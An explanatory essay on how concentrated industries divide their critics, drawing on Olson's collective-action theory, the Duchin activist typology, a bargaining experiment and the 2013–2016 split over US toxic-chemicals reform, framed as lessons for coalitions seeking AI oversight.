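# How concentrated industries have handled divided critics, and what this means for coalitions seeking AI oversight

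## How an industry can divide its critics: terms and background

A concentrated industry is one in which a few firms each have enough at stake to pay for their own political effort. Chemical makers, oil companies, social media platforms and the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) roughly fit this description. People who want such industries regulated usually work through many separate organisations, including environmental groups, unions, churches and parents' associations. Some are cooperative groups, which seek change by working with companies, and others are confrontational groups, which put pressure on companies through campaigns, boycotts or lawsuits. A coalition is a set of organisations that pool effort for a shared goal while each keeps its own leadership.

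Coalitions of this kind often break up, sometimes because a company has worked to divide them and sometimes because the members fall out over a disagreement they had from the start. Members of a coalition for AI oversight can agree in advance on how to treat a company's offers, but that will do little to resolve disagreements among themselves.

### Why a few firms organise more easily than many critics

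The usual explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) against the common assumption that people who share an interest will act on it. He focused on collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed. Examples include a favourable law and the defeat of an unfavourable one.

Suppose a proposed rule would cost five firms $100 million each and benefit 50 million people by $20 each. It would cost $500 million in total and yield $1 billion, so on a simple count it should pass. Suppose also that $10 million of lobbying by either side would shift its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. Cutting the chance of a $100 million loss by 20 points is worth $20 million to a firm, so any one firm would gain by paying for the whole campaign itself. For the public, $10 million of lobbying in favour is worth $200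 million in total but only $4 to each person. If each dollar of lobbying has the same effect, a firm can expect $2 back for every $1 it gives, while a person can expect $0.0000004.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain from providing the good even if it paid the full cost itself. The five firms are such a group. If the campaign cost $30 million, they would not be, since no firm would spend $30 million to gain $20 million. All five would still profit if they split the cost at $6 million each. Olson called this an "intermediate" group and thought its behaviour indeterminate, because each firm is tempted not to pay, but the others would notice and might stop paying too. The 50 million people are a "latent" group, in which nobody notices whether any one person contributes.

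He gave three cumulative reasons why size hurts a group. Each member of a large group gets a smaller share of the benefit. A small subset is also less likely to gain enough to carry the cost alone; in the example, 2.5 million people would have to contribute to break even. And the costs of finding people, bargaining with them and staffing an organisation rise with the number involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* adds that if a subset does start work, its members cannot punish the free riders by stopping without hurting themselves.

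None of this means that large groups never organise. As Econlib puts Olson's point, organisers have to find some way of giving people an incentive to join. The American Medical Association, in Olson's account, did it with medical journals and help in defending malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product. Critics of an industry who manage to organise have likewise found something to live on, perhaps member services, a foundation grant or a core of unusually committed people. Each then has its own funders and supporters to satisfy, which gives it reasons to differ from its neighbours. (That last step is an inference from Olson's argument; he was not writing about divided critics.)

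The theory has limits that matter for the cases. Olson thought it "not particularly useful" for studying philanthropic and religious organisations, and many critics of industry belong to one or the other. Someone who joins a campaign against a pesticide out of conviction is not weighing up a $20 benefit. Olson also denied that business as a whole has any special advantage. Single industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, but the National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to speak for all of them, could not stop measures it opposed, and some observers regarded its support as a "kiss of death". Small numbers help an industry most on narrow questions where nobody else has organised, and help less once other large organised groups join the dispute, so an industry has good reason to keep its critics few or divided.

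### Selective engagement, funding splits, reframing and preemption

Selective engagement means negotiating or working with some critics while leaving others out. *Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin* (Carter, 2002) reports that Nestlé did this when it faced a boycott over its marketing of infant formula in developing countries, first winning over some organisations and then setting up a commission that included former boycotters to monitor the company's conduct. A separate deal is an agreement that one coalition member reaches with the company without its partners.

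A funding split is a division among critics that arises or deepens because a company pays some of them. For example, a mining company might give a grant to one of two conservation groups fighting a mine. If the groups then quarrel over whether the grant bought the recipient's silence, their quarrel is a funding split even if the grant did not change the recipient's behavior.

Reframing means redefining what a dispute is about so that different people see themselves as the injured party. In 1994 the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds was paying a Washington public-relations firm, Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin, to recruit veterans' organisations against a proposed federal rule on indoor air. The campaign recast the rule, a threat to cigarette sales, as a burden on veterans' clubs. The firm's report, which Carter quotes, described the aim as reaching veterans' leaders "without appearing to be promoting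 a specific industry's interest". Reframing can also divide allies by drawing attention to a wedge issue, a question on which they already disagree.

Preemption, a national law's power to cancel or block state laws on the same subject, is a natural wedge issue. An industry may accept a national rule if it replaces stricter state ones. A group that spent ten years winning a strong law in one state will see that trade differently from a group whose members live in states with no law.

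### Duchin's four kinds of activist

The best-known industry account of how to divide critics is a 1991 speech by Ronald Duchin, a partner in the firm that R.J. Reynolds hired. Duchin had been a special assistant to the US Secretary of Defense and a spokesman for a veterans' organisation before he went into public relations. In the speech, which he gave to the National Cattlemen's Association, he sorted activists into four types and recommended a different treatment for each.

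| Type | Duchin's description | His advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radicals | Want to change the system and promote social justice | Isolate them |
| Idealists | Altruistic, with nothing to gain personally; less extreme than radicals in aims and methods | Persuade them that their position harms some other group, and so turn them into realists |
| Realists | Pragmatic, content with gradual change, willing to work within the system | Give them priority and draw them into a compromise |
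| Opportunists | Want power, success or celebrity | Let them share in a partial victory |

In *Managing Activism*, the public-relations critic John Stauber (2002) described how a company can divide its critics. The company approaches the realists, often through a friendly third party, and reaches a deal with them. It then takes the deal to the idealists, who first heard of the problem from the radicals, and tells them that serious people consider the problem solved. After that, it can dismiss the radicals as extremists. Stauber regards this as a trap, but a cooperative group might say that the company made a concession and the group was sensible to accept it. Which view is right depends on what the deal contained and whether holding out would have won more.

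The speech reached a wider public through the firm's opponents. Most of what outsiders knew about the firm came from Stauber and his co-author Sheldon Rampton, of the watchdog group Center for Media and Democracy, and Carter took the account of the speech from their books. Their newsletter had attacked the firm's "divide-and-conquer strategy" in its first issue, PR Watch (1993). When Carter's article appeared, Duchin called it "almost totally untrue", which is hard to reconcile with the tobacco companies' own files.

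A speech to a trade audience by someone who sells the service is weak evidence of what any client did. The tobacco files are better evidence. R.J. Reynolds paid the firm a retainer of $14,000 a month in late 1994, and Philip Morris listed $85,500 for the services of the firm's co-founder, Jack Mongoven, in 1993. In 1998 Mongoven advised Philip Morris to seek delay in the World Health Organization's planned tobacco treaty, or else to steer it towards protecting children and away from adult smokers. By June 1999 a Philip Morris executive was circulating the firm's notes on what countries said at the organisation's assembly. Carter reads this as the company acting on the advice, which seems plausible, but it does not show that the advice changed the treaty.

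The consultants also had a motive to exaggerate. In 1995 Duchin told R.J. Reynolds that the campaign group INFACT was a significant threat that he could help manage. Less than three years later, Mongoven told Philip Morris that INFACT was no longer the threat it had been. Circumstances may have changed, but Carter wonders whether the firm manipulated its clients as much as it manipulated their opponents.

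### The theory of organizational repression

The management scholars Timothy Werner (University of Texas at Austin), Natalie Holzaepfel and Olga Hawn (both University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill) have tried to develop a general theory of the kind of conduct Duchin advised. Their paper in the *Academy of Management Review* calls it "organizational repression", a term borrowed from research on how governments suppress dissent. An earlier version, *Towards a Theory of Organizational Repression of Stakeholder Collective Action*, defines it as a strategy to prevent, control or constrain collective action that aims to change an organisation. "Stakeholders" here means people other than shareholders with an interest in the company, such as employees, activists and local communities. The idea has precedents. *Soft Repression* (2004), for example, argued that non-government opponents of women's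 movements typically rely on ridicule, stigma and silencing.

The theory divides a movement's life into three phases and matches a company response to each. This account follows *How Companies Quietly Undercut Dissent*, a summary from the McCombs School of Business at Werner's university.

- **Emergence.** Individuals privately notice a grievance. The company tries to convince them that there is nothing worth organising over, or builds a reputation for never giving way, so that organising looks pointless.
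- **Coalescence.** People begin to organise. The company makes joining costly, or makes staying out pay. When flight attendants at Delta Air Lines were trying to unionise in 2024, Delta offered a 5% raise to nonunion workers only. Other companies have used demotions, awkward schedules and implied threats of dismissal.
- **Formalization.** The movement has members, a structure and outside allies. The company now tries to fracture the coalition and isolate its parts, with tactics that include lawsuits such as the one the pipeline company Energy Transfer brought against Greenpeace.

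The earlier version also predicts that companies will turn to repression when they see their critics as lacking legitimacy, as threatening the core of the business, and as having potential power but less actual power than the company. If that is right, a young coalition that opposes an industry's main product is the most likely to be repressed.

Werner and his colleagues have not yet tested any of this. They plan to use whistleblower reports, lawsuits and leaked documents to find out how often companies use these tactics and how well they work. Until then, the theory is a way of sorting cases, and only argument supports the claim that fracturing a coalition is the most effective response to a mature movement. Werner adds that a company that pushes too hard may provoke a backlash that strengthens the movement. The category of repression is also very wide, including both union-busting and greenwashing.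 Werner and his colleagues take no position on whether repression is good or bad, but the word implies disapproval, and it fits a threat to fire organisers much better than a meeting with a moderate environmental group.

### What counts as evidence

Accounts of divided critics tend to conflate four things that can each occur without the others: a document showing intent, a payment, a change of position and a political result.

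A document shows what its writer wanted, and the writer is often a consultant. According to SourceWatch's *Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin*, the firm proposed objectives for R.J. Reynolds in 1994 "which will not appear to have a direct linkage to RJR". One idea was to use concern about chemical sensitivities to build pressure for better ventilation in all buildings, which would take pressure off tobacco smoke. This is good evidence of what the firm was prepared to suggest, but showing that Reynolds adopted the plan would require a document from Reynolds. *Behind Enemy Lines* (Stauber and Rampton, 1996) published confidential reports to a chlorine industry body. One of the campaigners who read them remarked, "They are taking us more seriously than we sometimes take ourselves", but the reports have the same limit as evidence.

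A payment is even weaker evidence of motive, since companies like to fund groups that already agree with them. Anyone arguing that money changed a group's mind would want to know the group's position before the grant and how similar groups behaved without one. A group may also change its position because of new leadership, new facts or a better offer on the issue itself.

It is hardest to show that a company's tactics caused a result. In 2016 Amazon responded to a union drive at a Virginia warehouse by tracking where workers gathered and posting anti-union messages in bathroom stalls. The National Labor Relations Board made it admit to illegal surveillance and threats, and the drive failed, according to the McCombs School of Business. Both the conduct and the outcome are well documented, but the drive might have failed anyway. In the case of the Nestlé boycott, even the outcome is disputed.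 Stauber writes that activists remember the boycott as a victory, while people in the corporate world understand that Nestlé won, because the boycott ended and the company's marketing barely changed.

The available cases are also skewed. Baron (2003) observes that people generally remember the boycotts that worked, and that a full count would probably show that most failed. He adds that many firms change their policies early to avoid becoming targets, which leaves no campaign to study. The record of attempts to divide critics probably has a similar bias. The known attempts came to light because someone leaked a file, sued or boasted, and a quiet attempt that failed would leave little trace.

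Finally, critics also divide on their own. They compete for the same donors and disagree about how much compromise is acceptable. They often want different things. Some critics of AI companies worry mainly about bias and surveillance, while others worry mainly about losing control of very capable systems. A company that meets with one side and ignores the other may widen such a gap, intentionally or not. Showing that it did requires knowing how far apart the critics already were.

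## A bargaining experiment with one cooperative and one confrontational group

A company does not always gain when its critics split into those who negotiate and those who attack. In *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron, Neale and Rao (2016) model how the attackers let the negotiators demand more from the company. They then recruited people online to play these roles.

### How the bidding works

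The setting is internet privacy. Two firms sell technology that identifies people's computers so that advertisers can target them. Each could earn $100 from it, but one firm already has a basic privacy policy that costs it $10. Baron and colleagues call this firm the self-regulator. Its rival cares only about profit. A cooperative group and a confrontational group both want stronger privacy, which the game measures by the advertising revenue a firm gives up to provide it. Play goes as follows:

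1. The cooperative group decides whether to give money to the confrontational group's campaign. (In another version, the confrontational group asks for the money.)
2. Both firms learn how much harm the campaign would do. Each then offers the cooperative group a privacy policy of a certain strength, without seeing the other's offer.
3. The cooperative group picks a firm. That firm adopts the policy it offered and gets an endorsement, which brings in extra revenue.
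4. The confrontational group attacks the other firm, which gives in by adopting a policy that costs as much as the campaign would have.

Suppose the endorsement is worth $20 and the campaign would do $30 of harm. If one firm wins with an offer of $40, it loses $20 overall, while the other firm loses $30 and would have done better to offer $41. The same reasoning applies at every offer below $50. At $50 the winner loses $30 overall, the same as the other firm, so neither has a reason to go higher. When the cooperative group has no favourite and the firms know it, each firm therefore offers the value of the endorsement plus the harm it avoids. With harm of $45 the offers are $65, and with harm of $52 they are $72.

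Competition between the firms gives the cooperative group all the benefit of the endorsement and the protection. The offer also depends heavily on the threat. Without it, the firms would offer at most $20. Duchin advised companies to isolate the radicals and deal with the realists, and in this model a company that isolated the radicals would save $30 on its deal. A cooperative group that helped discredit the confrontational one would therefore reduce its own offer.

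### What favouritism changes

Baron and colleagues also let the cooperative group prefer one firm for reasons other than its offer, and assume the firms are unsure how strong that preference is. If the firms think it could be worth anything from $6 in the self-regulator's favour to $6 against, with all values equally likely, an extra dollar no longer guarantees a win, so both firms offer $44 instead of $50. If the range instead runs from $9 in favour to $3 against, the self-regulator offers $43 and its rival $45, and the self-regulator still wins 58% of the time.

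The confrontational group may also favour one firm and spend less on attacking it. That firm expects a milder campaign, so it offers less. Its rival faces a harsher campaign, so it offers more and becomes more attractive to the cooperative group, which partly offsets the favoured firm's advantage. In both cases, a good reputation saves the firm money, and the critics get less from the firm.

### Why pay for another group's campaign?

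The confrontational group has $10 of its own. The table shows what happens if the cooperative group adds to it, assuming no favouritism.

| Gift | Campaign spending | Harm | Each firm's offer | Offer minus gift | Offer plus harm, minus gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | $30 | $50 | $50 | $80 |
| $10 | $20 | $45 | $65 | $55 | $100 |
| $20 | $30 | $52 | $72 | $52 | $104 |

A cooperative group that cares only about its own result should give $10, because the first $10 raises the offers it receives by $15 but a second $10 raises them by only $7. A group that cares about the joint result also counts what the confrontational group wins from the firm it attacks, which equals the harm. For that group, the second $10 brings in $7 from each firm, or $14 in total, so it should give $20. According to the players' instructions, each $10 gift really costs $12 in lost future achievements, but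 this changes neither answer.

A foundation that funds both groups can achieve the same thing as a direct transfer between them. In 2013 the Tides Foundation gave $97,000 to the confrontational Rainforest Action Network and more than $100,000 to the cooperative Environmental Defense Fund. Baron and colleagues treat donors like this as strategic. They may be, but a foundation might also fund both groups simply because it likes both.

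### What the players did

The players came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and earned $1.00 to $1.50 for 6 to 12 minutes. The researchers dropped those who had misunderstood the game, which left 837 responses. They then combined the choices of randomly drawn players, 120,000 times for each version of the game, rather than having people play live.

Of the 161 people who played the cooperative group, 32% gave nothing, 50% gave $10 and 17% gave $20. Baron and colleagues take giving nothing as a sign that the player had not noticed how the campaign helped, although some may simply have disliked paying for an attack. Most players (58%) said they were aiming for the joint result, but only a quarter of those gave $20, the amount that would have made it highest. Of the players who cared only about their own result, 60% gave nothing and so earned less than they could have.

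The self-regulator's modest privacy policy cost $10 and gave the cooperative group nothing in this round of bargaining, but it led both groups to favour the firm strongly. Although the computer drew both firms' offers from the same range, 69% of the cooperative players chose the self-regulator. When confrontational players could set a separate budget for each target, they spent about $12 against the self-regulator and $21 against its rival. The people playing the firms seem to have expected some of this favouritism. They offered $8 to $14 less than the model predicts without it, and the self-regulator offered less than its rival.

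Baron and colleagues say the experiment measures these tendencies and does not test the theory. They expect professionals, who learn from experience, to see the link between threat and offer more clearly than the players did. They may be right, but professionals also answer to members and funders, who may object to financing another group's attacks even when the calculation favors it.

### The radical flank effect

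The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for the help or harm that a more extreme group brings a moderate one. Baron and colleagues cite earlier work on it, including Herbert Haines's book on the US civil rights movement, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream* (1988). The effect can work through bargaining, as in the model, when a company or government makes concessions to avoid something worse. It can also work through public opinion, if extremists make moderates look reasonable or discredit the whole movement.

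Most of the recent evidence is about public opinion. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group, whose tactics and aims varied, and then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the first group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and doused meat trucks in blood. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 when the other group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it did not. In the climate experiment, on a different scale, the figures were 73.2 and 69.3. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical aims alone made no difference to support for the moderates. Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them, but not for the wider cause.

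Simpson and his co-authors acknowledge that the design favours this result, because reading about the two groups in quick succession invites a comparison. A real campaign is a tougher test. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil, a group known for disruptive protests, blocked London's M25 motorway. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with greater support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth. But the study had no comparison group that had missed the protests, and people who followed climate news more closely that fortnight might have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth anyway.

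Other experiments give less support for the effect. The largest, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, was a preregistered study of 8,001 people in France. It compared a control condition with a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade and damage to infrastructure. Extreme protest did not benefit a moderate group, and it lowered support for both the activists and climate policies. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch et al., 2024) found that moderates benefited in a British experiment about university catering but not in an American one about fracking.

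Evidence is also mixed on whether extreme tactics damage the cause itself. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* (Feinberg and colleagues, 2020) found in three experiments that they did. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes studies of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults in which extreme protest hurt the activists but not the climate movement. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) likewise found that people disliked obstructive protest but did not significantly change their views on climate goals.

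These experiments mostly leave out opponents, who can try to portray moderates and radicals as the same people. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, describe how Britain's Conservative government did this to the Labour Party, which opposed new oil and gas licences, with one minister calling Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Between May and July 2023, opinion moved against a ban on new licences, mainly among Conservative voters, but it later moved back. They attribute the initial shift more to the government's arguments, including those about dependence on Russia, than to the protests. In their own survey, only 17 of 250 people could state Just Stop Oil's demand with reasonable accuracy. They judge that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

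None of this settles the bargaining version, which does not depend on the public liking any group. A company will make concessions to avoid a campaign that most people find obnoxious if the campaign would do it enough harm. *The Allies Of Others* (Odziemkowska, 2019), a dissertation that followed 118 environmental groups and 300 large US firms over 25 years, provides the most relevant field evidence. It found that attacks from the wider movement made partnerships between firms and groups more likely, which is consistent with the model. But the effect weakened or vanished where radicals and moderates had few cooperative ties, apparently because a moderate group that works with a hated company risks punishment from its peers.

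### When the two groups want different things

Baron and colleagues assume that both groups want more privacy and value each other's gains. Even without shared aims, a purely self-interested cooperative group would profit from giving $10, because only the firms' fear matters. Shared aims do matter for the second $10, and they matter much more to the confrontational group. Suppose that group wants to ban the tracking technology and thinks an endorsed privacy policy will help the technology survive. Its campaign then strengthens a deal it opposes, so it has good reason to attack the endorsed firm too.

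Something like this happened to Staples, the office supplies chain, which stopped buying from a paper company accused of deforestation in Indonesia. It resumed after the supplier made a forest pledge that Greenpeace helped to monitor. The Rainforest Action Network criticised Staples and protested at its stores while Staples was working with Greenpeace. Baron and colleagues use the case to show how pressure from one group makes another a more attractive partner.

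Legislation makes such disagreements harder to avoid. In the model, each group wins a separate concession from a separate firm, so the groups never have to agree. But a law has one text, and a compromise that a cooperative group accepts may rule out what its allies wanted. Deals with single firms could also weaken the pressure for a law. In a set of slides, the management scholar Mary-Hunter McDonnell (2021) suggests that the ease of targeting firms may weaken the persistent mobilisation that comprehensive reform requires. She also suggests that cooperation may spread reform through an industry better than confrontation does, and that new regulation needs some companies to champion it.

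### When the endorsement protects only in part

In the model, an endorsement stops the attack completely, but in practice the protection is less complete. Walmart's partnership with the Environmental Defense Fund may have deterred some environmental critics, but union-backed groups kept up their campaign over the company's treatment of unions.

In a chapter written with McDonnell, Odziemkowska reports that firms faced an average of 0.96 hostile challenges in the four years before a partnership with an environmental group and 0.81 in the four years after. Results varied widely. Other environmental groups challenged Coca-Cola about four times a year before it began working with Greenpeace on refrigeration, and once every two years afterward. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, saw no drop after partnering with two conservation groups. In Canada, Greenpeace publicly attacked a partnership between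 another environmental group and a grocery chain shortly after it was announced. In an earlier study, McDonnell found a much larger benefit, with attacks falling 56% in the year after a firm co-sponsored a campaign with activists. Simple before-and-after figures probably overstate the benefit of partnerships. Many firms look for a partner only after environmental groups have targeted them, as the Rotman School of Management notes, so attacks might have subsided from that peak anyway.

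If an endorsement prevents only half the harm, a firm facing a $30 campaign should offer $35, instead of the $50 that full protection would justify. A $10 gift to the campaign would then raise the offer by just $7.50, so a cooperative group that cares only about its own earnings should give nothing. With the experiment's numbers, giving $10 leaves the group better off only if the endorsement prevents more than two-thirds of the harm.

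*Ripple effects* (Odziemkowska and McDonnell, 2024), a study of 136 environmental groups and 600 US firms, found that firms faced less hostility after working with a group that was well connected in the movement or had a record of confrontation. Other activists may reason that a group which usually fights companies would not endorse a bad one. If so, firms get the most protection from working with a group that has not specialised in cooperation, whereas in the model one group cooperates and another confronts.

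Giving an endorsement is also risky for the group, and the model omits this risk. McDonnell, Odziemkowska and Pontikes (2021), in *Bad Company*, found that after the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, environmental groups that had collaborated with the oil and gas industry lost public support, while those that had fought it gained some. UC Davis, where Pontikes teaches, puts the collaborators' average loss at 61% of their contributions. A group that takes this risk seriously should ask for more in return than the model implies, or refuse to endorse anyone in an industry prone to disasters.

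### When promises are broken

A firm gets its endorsement immediately but pays for its privacy policy over years, so once the confrontational group has targeted another firm, the endorsed firm can save money by quietly weakening the policy. A cooperative group that expects this should discount the firm's promises. A $65 promise with an even chance of being kept is worth $32.50, less than the $45 that the other firm concedes under attack. This may explain some of the favouritism in the experiment. Players who thought their chosen firm was likely to deliver a strong policy were more inclined to pick the self-regulator, perhaps because its existing policy made its promises more believable.

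One remedy is to maintain the threat of a campaign. The animal rights group PETA worked with McDonald's for nine years, then ended the truce in 2009 in a dispute over how to slaughter chickens and launched a "McCruelty" campaign. PETA could do this because it was willing to confront companies itself. A group that only cooperates has to rely on others to resume campaigning.

The confrontational side has to keep its word too. The players' instructions, in the experiment's *Supplemental Appendix*, state that the campaign will stop as soon as the target adopts a strong enough policy. If a campaign will continue whatever the firm does, the firm has no reason to concede anything to end it. But no single group controls all the others. In 2004, while PETA was still working with McDonald's, the Animal Rights Militia attacked two of the company's restaurants in California. A company that expects such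 attacks whatever it signs will pay for the endorsement's effect on sales ($20 in the example) but nothing for protection.

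## Chemicals: the split over US toxics law, 2013–2026

Critics who want a new law have to live with a single text, unlike the two groups in the privacy experiment. In May 2013 a compromise bill divided Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families, a coalition of about 450 organisations seeking stricter control of toxic chemicals in the United States. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a founding member, supported the bill, but its partners came to oppose it. A much-revised version became law in 2016, and by 2026 EDF and its former opponents were defending that law together against an attempt to rewrite it.

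### What the 1976 law failed to do

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to control industrial chemicals, including those in plastic bottles and children's pyjamas. The act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to prove that a chemical was dangerous. A manufacturer had to notify the agency 90 days before selling a new chemical and hand over any toxicity data it had, but it did not have to collect any. To demand tests, the EPA needed evidence that the chemical might pose an "unreasonable risk", and without tests it rarely had any. In *The Chemical Industry Divides an Environmental Coalition into Disarray* (Truthout, 2013), the environmental writer Peter Montague pointed out that this gave companies a reason not to test. He wrote that about 700 new chemicals reached the market untested each year.

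Older chemicals were harder still to restrict. In 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of an EPA ban on asbestos because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way of dealing with the risk. After that the EPA almost stopped trying to restrict older chemicals. According to New York Times figures that Montague quotes, the agency had tested 200 of the roughly 85,000 chemicals on the register and restricted fewer than a dozen.

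### From the Louisville Charter to a national coalition

In May 2004 campaigners against toxic pollution met in Louisville, Kentucky, and wrote the Louisville Charter for Safer Chemicals. It called for safety data on every chemical and an end to the use of the most dangerous ones. Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, took up the cause in 2005. His Kid-Safe Chemicals Act of 2008 would have reversed the burden of proof in the 1976 law. It would have kept chemicals without basic safety data off the market and required manufacturers to show a "reasonable certainty of no harm". The EPA would have had 15 years to check every industrial chemical against that test, and would have acted first on hazardous chemicals found in newborns' umbilical cord blood.

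The local groups behind the charter had members across the country but few lobbyists in Washington. National organisations such as EDF and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) had lobbyists and scientists, and needed voters to press their senators. In August 2009 they formed a coalition called Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families, whose demands were much the same as the charter's. By 2013 its member groups had perhaps 11 million members in total, on Montague's figures. Richard Denison, a scientist at EDF, was one of the coalition's two listed experts and the first of the two spokespeople named in its launch announcement.

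For four years the coalition failed to get a law passed. The watchdog group Common Cause counted $375 million in chemical industry lobbying between 2005 and 2012. Lautenberg weakened his bill each time he reintroduced it, and according to Montague, the April 2013 version had already lost its precautionary approach and its special protection for babies. Reformers had made concessions for years before EDF split from its allies, and had gained nothing in return.

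### The break of May 2013

On 22 May 2013 Lautenberg set that bill aside and announced a compromise, the Chemical Safety Improvement Act, with David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican and the senior member of his party on the environment committee. Faegre Drinker's *Bipartisan Legislation to Reform TSCA Introduced in U.S. Senate* (2013) reports that 14 senators from both parties backed it. Lautenberg died 12 days after the announcement.

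Both EDF and the American Chemistry Council, the chemical manufacturers' trade association, praised the bill, according to Winston & Strawn's *Senators Lautenberg and Vitter Introduce Bi-Partisan TSCA Reform Bill* (2013). The other groups did not immediately reject it. Andy Igrejas, the coalition's director, called it "definitely a compromise" but a clear improvement on the existing law, in WHYY's *New chemical safety bill from Lautenberg, Vitter may finally strengthen regulations* (2013). The environmental law group Earthjustice described it as a "compromise, step forward" in *Senators Lautenberg and Vitter Introduce Toxics Bill* (2013). NRDC was more critical, crediting both senators but saying in *Toxic Reform Bill Needs to be Improved to Protect Public* that it could not support the bill as it stood.

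Positions hardened within weeks. On 5 June Denison published EDF's reasons for backing the bill. The next day Andrews (2013) gave a polite but firm reply for the Environmental Working Group (EWG) in *Why EWG Opposes Chemical Safety Improvement Act*. The coalition decided to say that it did not support the legislation "in its current form". Montague's article described EDF as the only environmental group in favour.

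The early welcome, which Montague leaves out, weakens his account of a sell-out. If the coalition's own director first saw the bill as a clear improvement, EDF's support was not an obvious betrayal. The groups disagreed about how bad the flaws were, and about whether it was safer to support the bill and try to amend it or to oppose it until it was amended.

Preemption was the most contentious issue. Montague read the bill as stopping states from enforcing many of their existing chemical laws and from passing new ones. His examples were California's Proposition 65, which makes businesses warn customers about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects, Washington state's limits on flame retardants, and Maine's plan to remove mercury from products. The California attorney general's office said the draft "cripples the police powers that California relies upon to protect public health". Campaigners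 had won these laws state by state while Congress did nothing, and under the bill a group in Maine would have given up a working law for a promise that the EPA would do better.

The bill's safety standard required that a chemical pose "no unreasonable risk of harm". The word "unreasonable" came from the 1976 law, under which the EPA had weighed harm against the cost of preventing it. Suppose a solvent causes ten cancers a year and replacing it would cost manufacturers $500 million. If the EPA considers only health, it can call the risk unreasonable and then look for the best remedy. If it must also consider cost, it may have to call the risk reasonable, and then it would never consider remedies. Montague expected the EPA to keep losing such arguments.

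NRDC objected that the bill also set no deadlines for reviewing chemicals or acting on them. Winston & Strawn's *Industry, Environmental Groups React to Chemical Safety Improvement Act* (2013) quotes the clause at issue, under which the EPA would "make every effort" to finish sorting chemicals by priority "in a timely manner". Montague warned that once the EPA had cleared a chemical, people suing over an illness would be unable to show a jury newer evidence.

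Denison's two roles made the quarrel worse. He was still the coalition's adviser and spokesman while he lobbied senators for a bill the coalition opposed, so a senator might not know which organisation he was speaking for. According to Montague, EDF urged readers of its website to support the bill and mentioned its part in founding the coalition, but did not mention that the coalition opposed the bill.

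### Did the chemical industry seek the split?

By 2013, the American Chemistry Council had good reasons to want some kind of federal law. State legislatures were passing their own restrictions, and a manufacturer that sells nationally would rather follow one set of rules. Caridad (2013), in a trade magazine for makers of spray products, reported that one industry association wanted a stronger federal system instead of "a patchwork of state-by-state" regulation. It seems likely that industry accepted more power for the EPA in exchange for less power for the states.

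The council endorsed the Lautenberg–Vitter bill, and its president, Calvin Dooley, said he was "delighted there's a path forward". It also cultivated Tom Udall of New Mexico, who became the bill's lead Democratic sponsor after Lautenberg died. High Country News (2015) reports that national newspapers raised questions about the council's donations to Udall and a campaign advertisement it had sponsored.

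Some opponents went further and accused the council of writing the bill. In March 2015 Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, told reporters that computer coding in the draft proved it had come from the council. Udall called this "completely false" and said he and Vitter had written a first draft and then asked industry, environmental groups and other senators for comments. A reply in the Congressional Record (2016) quotes the New York Times reporter who looked into the charge: "Lots of players, including enviros, submitted drafts with proposed changes." Coding in a file can show that the council handled a draft, but not who decided what the bill would contain.

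On this evidence, the council gained from the split among its critics, but nobody has proved that it planned the split. Montague attributes it to "divide and conquer". He writes that once EDF was on board, Dooley could tell senators that reasonable environmentalists supported the bill and only extremists opposed it, which is the pattern Duchin recommended to the cattlemen in 1991. But Montague does not show that Dooley used this argument, and he produces no internal plan like those found in the tobacco companies' files. EDF had a long record of working with business and might have backed a bipartisan bill without any encouragement. Both groups endorsed a text that two senators had negotiated, but nobody has produced an agreement between EDF and the council, so "separate deal" is too strong a term.

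### From the 2013 bill to the 2016 law

The Lautenberg–Vitter bill never came to a vote. Boxer, who opposed it, chaired the environment committee until Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2015. Udall and Vitter then introduced a revised bill named after Lautenberg. By this time other groups had joined EDF in support. A statement backing the bill, circulated by Udall's office, carried the names of EDF, the National Wildlife Federation and two health organisations, the March of Dimes and the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine. *TSCA Reform* (2015), by Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that advises chemical companies, described a "murky world of political infighting" among Democratic senators.

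After a committee hearing in March 2015, the sponsors negotiated more changes to the bill. Denison wrote in *EDF applauds bipartisan breakthrough on TSCA reform legislation* that the new text dealt with each of the main concerns senators had raised at the hearing. Support then grew quickly. In *EDF Welcomes 14 Additional Cosponsors of the Lautenberg Act*, Denison counted 36 Senate sponsors, including 14 new ones, seven from each party. The House passed a shorter bill by 398 votes to 1 in June, and the Senate passed Udall's by voice vote in December. Negotiators merged the two, and President Obama signed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act in June 2016.

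| Clause | 2013 bill | 2015 Senate bill | 2016 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | "No unreasonable risk", silent on costs | "No unreasonable risk", ignoring costs | "Unreasonable risk", ignoring costs until the EPA chooses a remedy |
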